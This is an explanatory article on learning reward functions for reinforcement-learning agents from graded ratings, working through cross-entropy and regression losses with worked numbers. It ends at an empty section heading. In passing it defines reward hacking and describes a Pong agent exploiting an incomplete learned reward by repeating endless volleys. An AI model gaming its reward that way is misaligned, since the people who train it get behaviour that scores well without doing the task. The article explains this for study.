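# Learning a reward function from graded human ratings

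## What it means to learn a reward from ratings

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. A reward function scores each action the agent takes, and a training algorithm changes the agent to increase its total score. For many tasks nobody can write down the reward function, but almost anyone can watch a short clip of the agent and say whether it went well. Rating-based reinforcement learning uses these judgements. A rater grades clips on a short scale, for instance from "very bad" to "very good", a neural network learns to produce rewards that fit the grades, and the agent trains on those rewards. In most published experiments the rater is a short program rather than a person, which limits what those experiments can show.

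### A walker without a reward

Many of the experiments on ratings include a simulated walker, so it is a convenient example. The walker is a two-legged body in a physics simulator, and its task is to move forward without falling over. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which 24 numbers describe the walker at each small time step, covering its joint angles, its velocities and the orientation of its torso. These numbers are the state. The agent then outputs six numbers that set the forces on the limbs, and these are the action. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions or, strictly speaking, into a probability for each possible action.

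A reward is a number for a single step. The walker comes with a hand-written one, the environment reward, which pays for an upright torso and forward speed. The return is the sum of the rewards over a longer stretch, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^{t-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here σ is a segment of k steps, and s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. Training aims to maximize the return, not just the next reward, because an action that earns a high reward now can lead to low rewards later. For example, a walker rewarded for speed can earn a high reward by lunging forward, but then it falls and earns nothing.

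*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem as a Markov decision process without reward, augmented with ratings. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor, and n, the number of grades on the scale. A rater can give any segment a grade from 0 (worst) to n-1 (best). The learner must work out the task from a growing list of graded segments alone.

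An agent meant to learn from ratings alone can easily be given other information about the task accidentally. Many benchmark tasks end the episode when the robot falls over, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that such endings give the agent information about the task even when it never sees a reward. They replaced the endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn from feedback like everything else.

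The walker is a toy problem with a hand-written reward, but rewards for other tasks can be hard to write. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is not clear what function that would be. Simple approximations tend to produce behaviour that scores well without achieving the goal, a failure known as reward hacking. Goals can also conflict. Wu and colleagues describe a vehicle that is rewarded for following its planned path and penalised for collisions, and that meets an obstacle on the path. Whoever writes the reward has to decide in advance how much each term counts in every situation the vehicle might meet.

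*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes how practitioners adjust the reward, retrain the agent and look at its behaviour, repeating this until the behaviour is acceptable. So they rely on human judgement of behaviour even when they write the reward by hand. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) discusses recent work that treats even a hand-written reward only as evidence about what its designer wanted. On that view, a grade is another piece of evidence, and often one that takes less effort to provide.

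### The training loop

The basic loop comes from Christiano and colleagues, who asked people which of two clips was better. White and colleagues kept the loop but asked people to grade a single clip instead. For the walker, the loop runs as follows.

1. The agent acts. Its first policy is random, so the walker mostly twitches and collapses. The program stores every state and action.
2. The program cuts segments out of this record and shows some of them to the rater. White and colleagues used segments of 50 steps. To choose among candidates in their simulated experiments, they trained several reward models side by side and asked for a grade on the segment where the models' predictions differed most.
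3. Supervised learning fits the reward model, a neural network that takes one state and one action and returns one number. The aim, in the words of *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is a model that can "explain why" the segments got their ratings. In White and colleagues' version a cross-entropy loss measures how badly it does so.
4. A standard algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted rewards. Then the agent acts again, a little better, and the rater sees new segments.

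A reward model is useful because it can score far more steps than a rater can. In White and colleagues' walker experiment, the agent trained for 4 million steps on 1,000 simulated ratings, with an update to the reward model every 20,000 steps. Each rating covered a segment of 50 steps, so the rated segments covered at most 50,000 steps, or 1.25% of the total. For the rest, the agent relied on the reward model's estimate of how the rater would have judged them.

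Most policy training in this literature uses PPO (proximal policy optimization) or SAC (soft actor-critic). Both maximise whatever reward they receive, but they use old experience differently, which matters here because the reward changes as new grades come in. PPO learns from what the current policy has just done, so outdated rewards are a minor problem. SAC learns repeatedly from a large store of past steps, whose rewards may come from older versions of the reward model. Kharyal and colleagues therefore rescore the whole store after each update of the reward model. They took this technique from earlier preference-based work, which Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons.

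The loop as described collects ratings throughout training. In the simpler offline setting, researchers collect ratings once, fit the reward model, and then train the policy with no further feedback. This makes methods easier to compare because researchers don't have to decide how often to ask for ratings or which segments to show, so a difference in results comes from the loss function rather than those choices.

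It has two weaknesses. First, it needs a source of segments. Kharyal and colleagues trained a SAC agent on the environment reward and saved its behaviour during training, so their fixed set contained skilled behaviour from the start. That is a reasonable way to test a loss function, but in a task without a reward, somebody would need another source of good examples.

The other weakness is that a fixed set of ratings doesn't cover the new behaviour an agent develops as it learns. A reward model trained only on clips of a twitching walker has no data for scoring a running one. Christiano and colleagues tested this by gathering all their computed comparisons at the start of training, and the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same sequence of shots in endless volleys. The reward model had captured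 part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. They concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. In their main experiments, they asked for more feedback early on, and about half as often once training had run twice as long.

Wu and colleagues' method falls between these arrangements. Their agent generates its own segments, but all 2,000 ratings come early in training, so the reward model must score later behaviour using only those early ratings.

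### One grade, fifty steps

The reward model scores single steps, but the rater grades whole segments, so no single step has a label. The standard solution is to sum the model's predictions over the segment, with or without a discount, and compare the total with the grade. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) also sums per-step predictions over a clip, and it collects people's reasons for their choices to give the model more information than the choices alone.

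Suppose the walker strides well for forty steps, then trips and spends the last ten lying face down. The rater grades the segment "bad". Fitting to this grade lowers the segment's predicted return. Because that return is the sum of the predicted rewards for all fifty steps, fitting lowers the rewards for the good strides too. Countless ways of dividing the total among the steps would fit this one grade equally well.

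Other segments have to break the tie. The same strides also appear in segments with good grades, which push their scores back up, while lying face down appears only in bad ones. A single network scores every step from its state and action, so after many grades the strides should score higher than the fall. This works only if the segments are varied enough. If every stride in the data ends in a fall, fitting can't show that the stride itself was fine.

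Adding up rewards also assumes that a person's grade reflects the sum of how good each moment was. But Lee and colleagues suggest that a person may remember the end of a clip best, and one of their simulated raters imitates this by multiplying the weight of each step by 0.9 for every step that follows it. In a 50-step segment, the first step would then count for less than 1% as much as the last. The discount in White and colleagues' return instead gives earlier steps more weight. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, the fiftieth step gets about 61% of the weight of the first. If real raters do give more weight to endings, the model's weighting is slightly skewed in the wrong direction.

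Shorter segments narrow the gap because each grade is divided among fewer steps, but they are harder to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, and that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. They used clips of one to two seconds. Kharyal and colleagues found that 50 steps were too few to judge a hop by Hopper, a one-legged robot, so they showed clips of up to 200 steps. They note that much longer clips tend to make reward learning harder. *SP3O* (2026) justifies using segments with the extreme case of a person trying to compare drives that each last for hours.

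An earlier line of work avoided most of this difficulty by having people react to single moments. In TAMER, the framework that Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, a trainer watches the agent live and presses one key for praise and another for blame. The agent learns to predict this feedback for each state and action, then picks the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer's feedback already takes long-term effects into account. In Mountain Car, where a car rocks its way out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to praise a single action, so the program spread each key press over what had happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. The method learned quickly. With nine people as trainers, agents playing Tetris cleared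 about 66 lines a game by their third game. But it needs a trainer who can tell at a glance whether an action was right, and few people could judge six simultaneous forces on a walker's limbs that way. Grading a finished segment takes less insight, but an algorithm must then work out which actions led to the good segments. This is why rating-based methods use PPO or SAC to optimize their learned reward instead of always picking the action with the highest predicted reward.

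### Ratings from a hidden reward

Ratings can be simulated without a person by a short program that grades segments using the benchmark's own reward, which is hidden from the learner. The program adds up the reward over a segment and assigns a grade according to where the total falls between fixed thresholds. White and colleagues set the thresholds by dividing the largest possible range of reward for a segment evenly by the number of grades. If the walker's hidden reward runs from 0 to 1 per step, a 50-step segment can total anything from 0 to 50, and with five grades the thresholds fall at 10, 20, 30 and 40. A segment that totals 23 gets grade 2. Wu and colleagues set the thresholds by hand for each task. Kharyal and colleagues used uneven thresholds, with fine divisions among the poor segments that are most common early in training and coarser ones later.

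The main reason for using a simulated rater is to save human time. Wu and colleagues tested five scales on six tasks with ten runs each, or 300 training runs for a single method. If each run needs its own 2,000 ratings, the total is 600,000. The volunteers in White and colleagues' user study gave about 14 ratings a minute, so one person would need more than 700 hours. A simulated rater answers instantly. Lee and colleagues point out that simulation also makes the outcome measurable, because the hidden reward that produces the feedback can also score the finished agent. With a human rater, nobody has access to the reward function in the person's head.

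Simulated grades make the test easier. They are based on a sum of per-step rewards, so the assumption behind the reward model holds by construction. They are not affected by fatigue or shifting standards. They can also depend on information that no clip shows. Some of the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used originally penalised large torques, and they removed those penalties because a person watching a video cannot see torques.

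People grade differently from simulated raters. The eight participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study often gave different grades to clips with similar hidden returns, and they chose scales of 4 to 12 grades. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so the same stumble might earn a "good" in the first hour and a "bad" in the tenth. We also can't assume that results with simulated feedback will match results with people apart from a little noise. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), two methods performed about the same with human and computed comparisons, but a third did far worse with the computed ones. White and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues tested their methods with both people and simulated ratings, while Wu and colleagues used only simulated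 ratings.

### A class, a number or a place in an order

A grade from a human or simulated rater carries much less information than the judgement behind it. The simulated rater computes a total reward of 23 for the segment but reports only a grade of 2. Researchers must choose what that grade implies about the reward, and they have done so in three ways.

White and colleagues treat the grade as a class. In their model, all segments graded 2 have returns between the same lower and upper boundaries. This assumes that the rater's boundaries between grades don't change.

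A grade can also be treated as a number. A grade of 2 then becomes a target, directly or after rescaling, and the predicted return should come close to it. The spacing of the scale now matters, so somebody has to decide whether the step from "very bad" to "bad" is as large as the step from "good" to "very good". Wu and colleagues use this reading alongside the first, reasoning that people do both when they grade.

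Kharyal and colleagues use grades only to order segments, so a segment graded 2 is better than any graded 1 and worse than any graded 3. The grades need no particular spacing, and the model doesn't have to locate boundaries between them. The rater only has to be consistent enough to give better segments higher grades. The drawback is that the model can't learn from the grades how much better one segment is than another.

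## Ratings as ordered classes: the cross-entropy loss

The first approach in rating-based reinforcement learning was to treat ratings as ordered classes, and later methods either build on its loss function or offer alternatives to it. White and colleagues use a reward model that produces one number per step, whereas the rater picks one of n grades for a segment. To connect the two, they rescale the segments' predicted returns to run from 0 to 1, divide that range into one interval per grade, and compute the probability of each grade from the segment's position in the range. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the rater's grades more probable.

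### From a return to a probability

Nothing in a set of grades determines whether a good segment should be worth 5 or 5,000, so the predicted return R̂(σ) has an arbitrary scale. White and colleagues therefore rescale it:

$$x(\sigma) = \frac{\hat R(\sigma) - \min \hat R}{\max \hat R - \min \hat R}$$

The minimum and maximum run over all rated segments. The segment that the model currently estimates to be the worst has x = 0, and the one it estimates to be the best has x = 1.

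The class boundaries divide this range, with B_0 = 0 and B_n = 1. To set the others, the program sorts the rated segments by x and places the boundaries so that each interval holds as many segments as the rater assigned to that class. Each of these boundaries lies halfway between the segments on either side of it.

Suppose a rater graded six segments on a three-grade scale, with three 0s, two 1s and one 2. The reward model currently places them at x = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The first boundary must have three segments below it, so it falls midway between 0.3 and 0.5, at 0.4. The second falls midway between 0.8 and 1, at 0.9.

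White and colleagues wanted the boundaries to adapt to the rater, since one person may call most segments "very bad" and another hardly any. Counting does this, but it only makes the class sizes match. If the rater gave three segments a 0, the three with the lowest predicted returns land in the bottom interval, even if they are not the ones the rater gave a 0. An untrained reward model therefore starts with classes of the right size that most likely contain the wrong segments, and training with the loss is meant to correct this.

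Each grade i gets a score that depends on where x lies relative to the grade's two boundaries, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

$$s_i(x) = -k\,(x-B_i)(x-B_{i+1}), \qquad Q_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{s_j(x)}}$$

A grade's score is positive between its two boundaries because one bracket is positive and the other negative. Outside them the score is negative and drops quickly with distance. The researcher chooses the positive constant k, which White and colleagues describe as modelling the noisiness of human labels. When k is high, the rater almost always picks the grade whose interval contains x, and when k is low, other grades are nearly as likely.

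For the segment at x = 0.5, the scores are -0.05k for grade 0, 0.04k for grade 1 and -0.2k for grade 2. The table gives the resulting probabilities for all six segments.

| Position x | Probability of grades 0, 1, 2 when k = 30 | Probability of grades 0, 1, 2 when k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.48, 0.33, 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.45, 0.34, 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.94, 0.06, 0.00 | 0.39, 0.36, 0.25 |
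| 0.5 | 0.06, 0.94, 0.00 | 0.34, 0.37, 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.00, 0.86, 0.14 | 0.26, 0.38, 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.00, 0.14, 0.86 | 0.22, 0.38, 0.40 |

The cross-entropy loss adds up, over all rated segments, minus the log of the probability of the grade received. Writing c(σ) for that grade:

$$L = -\sum_{\sigma} \ln Q_{c(\sigma)}\big(x(\sigma)\big)$$

If the rater's grades agree with the model's order, so that the three lowest segments have the 0s and the highest has the 2, the average loss per segment is about 0.07 with k = 30. With k = 1 it is 0.89, even though every segment is in the right interval. That is only slightly better than the loss of 1.10 from giving all three grades equal probability.

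If the rater swaps two grades, giving a 1 to the segment at 0.3 and a 0 to the one at 0.5, the boundaries don't move because the class sizes haven't changed. With k = 30, the combined loss on these two segments rises from 0.13 to 5.5, and training will push hard to reverse their order. With k = 1, the loss rises only from 1.93 to 2.11.

An ordered logit model is a standard way to learn from data how sharp the classes should be. It treats the probability that a grade is i or lower as a logistic function of a threshold minus a score, and fits the thresholds and scores together. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to people's graded comparisons of language-model responses. It shows that the method needs an extra penalty to stop the scores and thresholds from growing without limit, because once every example sits in its correct interval, stretching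 them all further keeps making the model more confident. White and colleagues' x can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so their model doesn't have this problem. For the same reason, it can't learn how consistent the rater is by stretching its scores, so that information has to come in through k.

Rescaling causes problems when the segments in the calculation are too alike. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, took their ratings from Google's Gemini model and computed both x and the boundaries within each training batch. Early in training most ratings are "bad", so some batches contain only one grade. White and colleagues' rule gives an unused grade an interval of zero width. If every segment in a batch has grade 0, grade 0's interval therefore covers the whole range, and the intervals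 for the other grades all shrink to the single point x = 1.

But rescaling still puts one segment at x = 1. Every score is zero there, so each of the n grades gets the same probability. With five grades, the loss on that segment is ln 5, about 1.6, even if all the segments in the batch are almost equally bad and the reward model's predictions are correct. Luu and colleagues report that such batches disrupt the choice of boundaries and that the reward model tends to end up predicting the dominant grade everywhere.

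### Does the loss ignore the order of the grades?

Wu and colleagues object that the cross-entropy loss "treats each rating class independently" and penalises only misclassification. They argue that a 3 should be closer to a 4 than to a 1, which this loss does not reflect. This is their main reason for adding a second loss that treats grades as numbers.

An ordinary classifier has a separate output for each grade, so it can give high probabilities to grades 0 and 4 and almost none to the grades between them. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the grade the rater gave, so the loss is the same whether the rest of the probability went to a neighbouring grade or a distant one.

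*Loss Functions for Preference Levels* (Rennie and Srebro, 2005) compared several losses on MovieLens, a collection of people's film ratings. Placing ordered thresholds along a single score worked much better than treating the grades as unrelated classes or using plain squared error, which treats them as numbers.

White and colleagues' model belongs with the threshold methods, because all n of its probabilities come from the single number x. To see what that implies, compare two neighbouring grades. The log of the ratio of their probabilities is the difference between their scores:

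$$\ln\frac{Q_{i+1}}{Q_i} = -k(x-B_{i+1})(x-B_{i+2}) + k(x-B_i)(x-B_{i+1})$$

Both terms contain the factor (x - B_{i+1}). Taking it out leaves (x - B_i) - (x - B_{i+2}), in which x cancels:

$$\ln\frac{Q_{i+1}}{Q_i} = k\,(B_{i+2}-B_i)\,(x-B_{i+1})$$

Two adjacent grades are equally probable at the boundary between them. Above it the higher grade is more probable, below it the lower one is, and the log-odds between them change linearly with x. The most probable grade is therefore the one whose interval contains x, and the probabilities fall with each step away from it in either direction, wherever the boundaries are. White and colleagues' formula produces this single peak automatically, whereas *Approximately Unimodal Likelihood Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) studies models in which it is a design requirement and classes them with other models whose shape the designer constrains in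 advance.

The effect on the loss is large. For example, five classes of equal width have boundaries at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a segment at x = 0.1 is in the middle of the bottom class. With k = 30, the losses are as follows.

| Grade received | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.3 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

Each further grade of error crosses one more boundary, and each boundary is farther from x than the last. The four boundaries add 1.2, 3.6, 6.0 and 8.4 to the loss. Being wrong by two grades therefore adds four times as much loss as being wrong by one, and being wrong by four grades adds sixteen times as much. Wu and colleagues' own example comes out as they intend. For a segment with grade 3, the loss is about 1.5 for a prediction in the middle of class 4 and about 5.3 for one in the middle of class 1.

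The all-threshold loss, which did best in Rennie and Srebro's comparison, has almost the same structure. It adds a penalty at every threshold, and the penalty is large when the score is on the wrong side. Afsharrad and colleagues note that the total grows with the size of the error. They chose this loss over one that checks only the two boundaries of the correct class because of Rennie and Srebro's results. With their logistic penalty, raising the grade by one changes the loss by the threshold between the two grades minus the score. In White and colleagues' loss the change is k(B_{i+2} - B_i)(B_{i+1} - x), which is also a threshold minus a position, multiplied by a constant if the classes have equal widths. In that case, after rescaling, the two losses differ only by a term that is the same for every grade. That term affects how training moves x, but not how much worse a distant error is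 than a near one.

Wu and colleagues' criticism is therefore wrong as a general statement about this loss, though it is closer to true when k is low. With k = 1, the five losses in the table would be 1.40, 1.44, 1.56, 1.76 and 2.04. They still increase with distance, but the loss for a rating of "very good" on a segment that the model places among the worst is only 46% higher than the loss for the correct rating.

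A narrower, valid criticism is that the loss ignores the distances between grades on the rater's scale. It sets the class boundaries from the predicted returns and the class sizes. If the rater meant the step from "ok" to "good" to be twice the step from "bad" to "ok", the loss would not reflect that.

### The pull towards the middle of a class

Kharyal and colleagues object instead that the loss draws the predicted returns of all segments with the same grade towards the midpoint of that grade's interval, and so ignores the differences among those segments. Suppose the walker runs smoothly in one segment and stumbles in another, and a rater calls both "good". If fitting drives their predicted returns together, the agent has less incentive to run smoothly.

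White and colleagues write that the probability of a grade is highest when x is at the midpoint of its class and decreases steadily as x moves away. That is true of the grade's score, but the probability also depends on the scores of all the other grades. In the five-class example with k = 30, the probability of grade 0 is 0.76 at the midpoint of the bottom class and 0.92 at x = 0. It rises because moving x down from the midpoint lowers the score for grade 0 slightly and lowers the other scores much more.

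The gradient of the loss shows where training moves each segment. Write m_i for the midpoint of class i, halfway between B_i and B_{i+1}, and hold the boundaries fixed. The loss for a segment with grade c is

$$\ell_c(x) = k(x-B_c)(x-B_{c+1}) + \ln\sum_j e^{-k(x-B_j)(x-B_{j+1})}$$

The first term has the derivative 2k(x - m_c). The derivative of the second is the same kind of expression averaged over all classes, with a minus sign and with the model's probabilities as weights. The two x's cancel:

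$$\frac{d\ell_c}{dx} = 2k(x-m_c) - 2k\sum_j Q_j(x)\,(x-m_j) = 2k\,\Big(\sum_j Q_j(x)\,m_j - m_c\Big)$$

The sum in the last bracket is the expected midpoint, the average position of the grade that the model predicts. Training lowers x if this average is above the midpoint of the grade received, and raises x if it is below. The derivative in Kharyal and colleagues' appendix simplifies to the same expression.

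For a segment with the lowest grade, the expected midpoint is never below m_0, because every other class lies higher. The gradient is therefore always positive, and training pushes x past the midpoint towards 0. Likewise, it pushes segments with the top grade up towards 1. With only two grades, there are no inner classes and so no pull towards a midpoint, and the model reduces to ordinary logistic regression with a threshold at B_1.

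The loss for each inner class has a single lowest point, because the expected midpoint rises with x and can cross m_c only once. The next table shows where that point is with five equal classes.

| Grade received | Midpoint of its class | Loss is lowest at x =, when k = 30 | Loss is lowest at x =, when k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 1 |
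| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

With k = 30, the objection holds for grades 1, 2 and 3, and the pull toward the class midpoint is strong. A segment at x = 0.35 with grade 1 has a gradient of about 3.0, which matches the gradient of k times the squared distance to the midpoint. Within these inner classes, the classification loss therefore behaves almost exactly like a regression loss whose targets are the class midpoints.

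With k = 1, the probabilities are so even that the expected midpoint stays between 0.43 and 0.57 for every possible x. Segments with grades 0 and 1 both move down, segments with grades 3 and 4 both move up, and only grade 2 has a target inside the range. Grade 0 still gets a stronger push than grade 1, which helps to keep the two apart. A very high k also weakens the squeeze, because the model assigns nearly all the probability to the right grade over most of an interval. With k = 300, a segment at x = 0.35 with grade 1 has a gradient of only 0.3.

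Classes of unequal width move the targets further from the midpoints. In the six-segment example, the middle class runs from 0.4 to 0.9, with a midpoint of 0.65, but with k = 30 the loss for grade 1 is lowest at about 0.61. The loss for the bottom class is lowest at 0, but its gradient shrinks quickly below the class boundary, from 1.7 for the segment at x = 0.3 to less than 0.01 for the one at 0.1. Segments well below the boundary can therefore stay spread out.

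Kharyal and colleagues' appendix places the minimum of the loss at either boundary or at the midpoint. This can't be right in general, because the loss has only one minimum and it isn't usually at a boundary. Their practical point still holds for the inner classes, and they use it in their formal comparison of this loss with their own ranking method, R4. White and colleagues acknowledge that their reward function may be less refined than one learned from comparisons, because their method isn't designed to distinguish segments with the same grade.

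One modification makes the role of the midpoint explicit. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examine a variant that scores each grade by the distance between x and the class midpoint. Completing the square shows how it relates to the original. If w_i is the width of class i, then

$$-k(x-B_i)(x-B_{i+1}) = -k(x-m_i)^2 + \frac{k\,w_i^2}{4}$$

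The variant keeps the first term on the right, the squared distance, and drops the second. If all classes have the same width, the second term is the same for every grade, so it cancels in the softmax and the two models give identical probabilities.

When the classes have unequal widths, the variant differs from the original because it lacks the bonus for wide classes. Without the bonus, two neighbouring grades are equally probable halfway between their midpoints, which may not be where their boundary is. In the six-segment example, the midpoints are 0.2, 0.65 and 0.95, so the most probable grade changes at 0.425 and 0.8 instead of at the boundaries, 0.4 and 0.9. The counting rule had put the segment at 0.8 in the middle class, but under the variant it is a tie between grades 1 and 2. The variant can therefore undo the match between class sizes that the boundaries were meant to ensure.

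### What value should k have?

Published advice on k differs by a factor of 30. Wu and colleagues set it to 30 for their simulated ratings, and White and colleagues use the same value to illustrate the model. Luu and colleagues write the formula without k, which amounts to k = 1. Rose and colleagues recommend a value near 1. Their experiments vary k along with the rater's strictness and the network's optimiser, activation function and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training).

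Setting k = 1 gives a poor model of a rater. With five equal classes, the model can give no grade a probability above about 26% at any position, while random guessing would give 20%. A simulated rater that applies fixed thresholds to the hidden return is perfectly consistent, so even k = 30 assumes too much noise for it. Human raters are less consistent, but a person who gave the expected grade only a quarter of the time would be of little use.

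A low k makes more sense as a way to limit the damage from bad labels. Suppose the segment at x = 0.1, with five equal classes, is positioned correctly, but a rater presses the wrong key and grades it 4. With k = 30, the mistaken grade pulls x upward with a gradient of about 45, while a correct grade of 0 would pull it down with a gradient of 2.9, so it would take about fifteen correctly graded segments like it to offset one slip. With k = 1, the two gradients are 0.92 and 0.68. The steep penalty for distant errors addresses Wu and colleagues' objection about order, but it also makes the loss vulnerable to careless grades. Their simulated rater never presses the wrong key, so their experiments couldn't reveal this weakness.

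Some of the disagreement may come from treating k as comparable across experiments. With n classes of equal width, the log-odds of a grade over its neighbour are k/n² at the centre of the grade's class. At k = 30, this gives 7.5 for two grades, or odds of about 1,800 to 1, and 0.83 for six grades, or odds of 2.3 to 1. Wu and colleagues tested scales of two to six grades with k fixed at 30, so if their classes were roughly equal in width, they also changed the assumed rater noise. Keeping that noise constant would require raising k in proportion to n².

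A rater's strictness has a similar effect, since it determines the widths of the classes. Suppose the predicted returns are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a strict rater gives the lowest of five grades to 60% of segments and each of the others to 10%. The boundaries are then at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With k = 30, the lowest boundary is sharp because the class below it is wide, but the upper ones are blurred. Even at the centre of the class for grade 3, the model gives that grade a probability of only 36%, with 27% each for grades 2 and 4. The model is therefore least certain about the good segments, and distinguishing between these matters most for improving a half-trained agent.

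A single unusual segment can do the same. Suppose the six segments from the first example have predicted returns of 0, 40, 42, 44, 46 and 50, perhaps because the walker fell in one and walked in the rest. Rescaling squeezes the last five into the top fifth of the range and moves the boundaries to 0.86 and 0.96. The fourth segment still falls in the interval for grade 1, but with k = 30 the probability of that grade drops from 94% to 44%. So a value of k that suits one set of segments may be far too low for another, even with the same rater and the same scale.

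## Ratings as numbers: regression losses

A regression loss needs neither class boundaries nor k, because it trains the reward model to reproduce the grade itself. In the plainest version, which Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) use in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, the predicted rewards for a segment's steps should add up to its grade c(σ):

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\sigma}\Big(c(\sigma)-\sum_{t}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

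Here N is the number of rated segments. Suppose a 50-step segment of the walker has grade 3, and the model predicts an average reward of 0.04 per step. The predicted return is 2, which is 1 below the grade, so training raises the predicted rewards until they average 0.06. If the rater sometimes gives similar segments a 3 and sometimes a 4, the model learns to predict the average of those grades, because the average minimises squared error.

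### Are the steps between grades equal?

This loss assumes that every step up the scale is worth the same amount of return, and nothing about the labels guarantees that.

A rater may see "good" and "very good" as close but "bad" and "good" as far apart. To this rater, the five grades might be worth 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, but regression gives them the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The order is right, so the agent still chooses correctly between two certain outcomes. But the agent maximises its expected return, and many of its choices are between gambles, where the spacing of the values also matters.

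Suppose an agent always earns a "good" for walking steadily, while running earns a "very good" 80% of the time and a "bad" the other 20%, when the agent stumbles. To the rater, walking is worth 9 and running is worth 8.2 on average. When the grades are treated as numbers, walking is worth 3 and running 3.4 on average, so the agent learns to run. The rater would want the agent to run only if it succeeded more than 89% of the time, but the agent prefers running once it succeeds more than 67% of the time.

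Simulated ratings rarely expose this problem. Metz and colleagues' program divides the range of hidden returns into ten bins of equal width, so each rating step represents the same increase in hidden return. White and colleagues' evenly spaced thresholds have the same effect. The uneven thresholds that Kharyal and colleagues used would break the assumption of equal steps, and many human raters presumably would too.

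### A logarithmic target

Wu and colleagues don't use the grade itself as the target. They add it up over the segment's steps, multiply by a constant α and take a logarithm. For a segment of T steps with grade c, the target is

$$R(\sigma)=\log\Big(1+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}c\Big)=\log(1+\alpha T c)$$

With α = 0.5, the value they chose, and 50 steps, grades 0 to 4 become about 0, 3.26, 3.93, 4.33 and 4.62. The table shows what share of the total range lies between each grade and the next, compared with equal spacing and with the rater from the example.

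| Step | Logarithmic target | Equal steps | Example rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very bad" to "bad" | 71% | 25% | 10% |
| "Bad" to "ok" | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| "Ok" to "good" | 9% | 25% | 40% |
| "Good" to "very good" | 6% | 25% | 10% |

Wu and colleagues use the logarithm for stability. Their first segments come from a random policy, so low grades dominate the data, and they say this can make the gradients unstable or biased. The logarithm does limit the influence of rare good segments. When a model still predicts 0 everywhere, the gradient with respect to the prediction is four times as large for a "very good" segment as for a "bad" one with raw grades as targets, but only 1.4 times as large with the logarithm.

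They also argue that compressing large values keeps training numerically stable. This is a reason to keep the targets small, but that doesn't require a logarithm. Without the logarithm, the top target would be 100, and dividing all the targets by 25 would bring them back to a range of 0 to 4 with equal steps.

The first problem with the logarithmic target can appear while the agent is only half trained. Suppose the walker can either shuffle, which always earns a "bad", or attempt a proper stride, which earns a "good" half the time and a "very bad" otherwise. The example rater values the shuffle at 1 and the attempt at 4.5 on average. Equal steps give 1 and 1.5, which still favours the attempt. The logarithmic target gives 3.26 and 2.17, so the agent gets a higher average reward by shuffling.

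Once the agent is good, most of its segments deserve a 3 or a 4, and the targets for these differ by only 0.28. The agent can still improve with such a small difference, because common implementations of PPO rescale the differences between actions before using them. But the difference has to be detectable despite the reward model's errors, and the loss does little to reduce those errors for highly rated segments. Predicting the "good" target for a "very good" segment adds 0.08 to the loss, whereas predicting the "very bad" target for a "bad" one adds 10.6, about 130 times as much. Good segments are also scarce among Wu and colleagues' early ratings.

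It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, because Wu and colleagues never compare the logarithm with equal steps. Their ablations change which losses they use and how they weight them, but not the target. In their full method, they use the classification loss alongside the regression loss, which may help separate the top grades.

The target also depends on the length of the segment. A "very good" over 50 steps and a "bad" over 200 steps both give log(101), or 4.62. Ignoring discounting, the implied reward per step is 0.065 for a "bad" segment of 50 steps but only 0.030 for a "very good" one of 200. This is harmless when all segments have the same length, but a dataset of mixed lengths would teach the model to assign more reward per step to short bad segments than to long good ones.

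The plain version has a milder form of the problem, since a grade of 4 implies a reward of 0.08 per step over 50 steps but 0.02 over 200. Comparing the grade with the average reward per step, instead of the sum, would fix this. Metz and colleagues' segments can be shorter than 50 steps when an episode ends, but their simulated rater also sums the reward, so its grades depend on segment length. A person grading the quality of the movement probably wouldn't adjust the grade for length.

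### A fixed scale and no room within a grade

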